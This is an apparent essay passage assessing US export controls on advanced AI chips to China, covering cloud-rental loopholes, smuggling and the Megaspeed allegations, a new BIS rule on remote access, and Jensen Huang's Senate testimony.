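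Critics conclude from evidence like this that the policy is failing. RealClearWorld's *The Limits of U.S. Export Controls on China* (2025) argues that controls are worthwhile only if they slow China significantly and give the United States time to extend its lead, and that the current ones do neither well enough. ITIF's *Trump Administration Gets H200 Chip Sales to China Right and Wrong* (2025) goes further and says that restrictions on American chips speed China's rise by sending buyers to local suppliers, which would mean that controls can do harm even when nobody evades them. Nvidia's supporters make a similar argument.

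Defenders answer that the controls should be judged against a China that could buy chips and chipmaking equipment freely. Tarun Chhabra, a former Biden White House official, says in ChinaTalk's *Tarun Chhabra on the Stakes of AI Competition* that the race would be much tighter without the controls. His interviewer suggests that SMIC would by now be ahead of Intel. Nobody can test that directly, and Chhabra is defending a policy of his own administration, but the mechanism is plausible. A plant with a 30% yield needs twice as much silicon and machine time per working chip as a plant with a 60% yield, so it makes half as many working chips if it can't buy more machines.

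There is some evidence that the controls are limiting China's supply of advanced chips. *Hard Then, Harder Now* (2025), a scholarly comparison with CoCom, cites reports that they have caused equipment shortages, severe bottlenecks and low yields at Chinese chipmakers. SemiAnalysis' *Fab Whack-A-Mole*, which harshly criticises the loopholes, still finds that the rules have slowed China and that the country has far fewer of Nvidia's H100s than it would like. A single phone with a 7-nanometre chip, or one good AI model, can't settle the matter, because the controls' defenders never claimed that China would be unable to make either. They claim that the controls limit how many good chips China can get, and they would be wrong if Chinese companies could get as many as they wanted, whether from SMIC or from Nvidia's customers abroad.

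SemiAnalysis says Huawei came closer to that partly by getting around weak customer checks at TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips. TSMC's plants in Taiwan have the newest machines and high yields, so chips obtained there entirely avoid the bottleneck that the equipment controls create.

### Chips outside China

A Chinese company can also use American chips without importing them, for example by renting time in a Malaysian data centre and having its engineers log in from Beijing. FPRI's *Breaking the Circuit* (2024) identified cloud computing as a particular weakness of the controls. According to Perry World House, ByteDance and Alibaba have trained large language models this way.

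Some supporters of strict controls see an advantage in renting chips to China instead of selling them. *America Should Rent, Not Sell, AI Chips to China*, a CNAS commentary (2025), argues that outright sales reduce America's lead for little benefit. An owner who rents out chips can see roughly how much computing a tenant uses and can end the contract, but a seller can't recall chips that have gone to China. However, the tenant keeps any model it has already trained, so ending the contract only affects later models.

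Diversion is plainly illegal and harder to measure. CNAS judges that smuggling has likely been large enough to undermine the controls significantly. In December 2025, Texas prosecutors announced the seizure of H200s and alleged attempts to smuggle at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips (Taipei Times, 2025). At roughly $30,000 each, that would be about 5,000 chips, enough for a serious training run but few for a large Chinese internet company.

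The allegations about Megaspeed, a data-centre company in Singapore, involve much larger sums. *After Jensen Huang’s Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (McGuire, 2026) describes them, drawing largely on The New York Times. In October 2023 BIS extended the licence requirement to companies headquartered in China wherever they operate. About three weeks later a newly formed Singapore company took over Megaspeed, and four days later Nvidia certified Megaspeed as a cloud provider. It had no customers and no experience of running data centres, and it ended the year with $5.7 million in cash. It then won a large commitment from Alibaba, raised billions of dollars and bought AI chips worth billions. Sellers shipped the chips without a licence because Megaspeed was, on paper, Singaporean.

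Megaspeed was reportedly put on Nvidia's internal "do not sell" list in June 2025, but it continued to receive chips from other Nvidia customers. McGuire suggests that one of them may have been Aivres, the American affiliate of Inspur, a Chinese server maker on the Entity List. Anyone could sell chips to Aivres without a licence, because the controls don't cover sales to Chinese firms inside the United States.

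These allegations could describe three situations. If a Chinese company controlled Megaspeed, sellers had needed a licence since November 2023. If chips went on to China, that was diversion. If Megaspeed was independent and only rented computing to Alibaba, the arrangement may have been lawful, although the government now disputes this. Morrison Foerster calls the new rule's claims about whether such past arrangements were legal "significant but contestable". Investigators haven't established which situation occurred, or whether Nvidia knew.

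The new rule is BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). According to the BIS (2026) press release, the Treasury and the National Security Council drafted it, which is odd because BIS issues the rule and must enforce it. A data centre needs a licence when a supplier knows that it will give Chinese companies more than 12 million units of computing power, or about 760 H200s, on the same scale where an A100 scores 4,992. DeepSeek's 2,048 H800s, which calculate as fast as H200s, would have been well over the limit. Linked data centres count as one, and a centre that takes on Chinese customers later needs a licence then. Centres that already had such customers have 90 days to get one.

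BIS also now requires a licence to send these chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, unless the recipient is an American-headquartered company and the supplier reports the transaction. A sale to a company like Megaspeed would now need a licence whether its real owner was Singaporean or Chinese. That's a simpler test than asking Nvidia to work out who really owns a new Singapore company. BIS has threatened countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions and tighter licensing, among other penalties. The rule also makes it harder for Chinese companies to have AI chips made abroad through companies that conceal their ownership.

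The rule is less strict than McGuire suggests when he welcomes it as a ban on China renting large quantities of chips. BIS will review the data-centre applications case by case, so a permissive administration could approve many of them. BIS has also exempted commercial recommendation systems, such as those that choose products or videos for users, on the grounds that they don't pose the same threat. The same chips can train other models, so BIS will need a way to check what a centre does with them.

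Huang gave his first public testimony on the affair to the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December. He said he had probably become aware around 2025 that some Nvidia chips might be reaching China illegally. He denied knowing at the time that Megaspeed was diverting chips, and said he couldn't be held accountable for whom his customers sold to. McGuire thinks the affair was at least a massive compliance failure. He expects Congress to pass further restrictions by the end of the year, including the MATCH Act, which would ban exports of all ASML's DUV immersion machines to China.

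Senators repeatedly asked Huang how many chips had gone to Megaspeed, and he didn't give them a number. McGuire wants investigators to use the records of Nvidia and all its customers to establish how many chips went to which data centres. Until they do, defenders of the controls can't show that the controls have kept China short of computing power, because nobody outside the companies knows how much Chinese developers have been using abroad.
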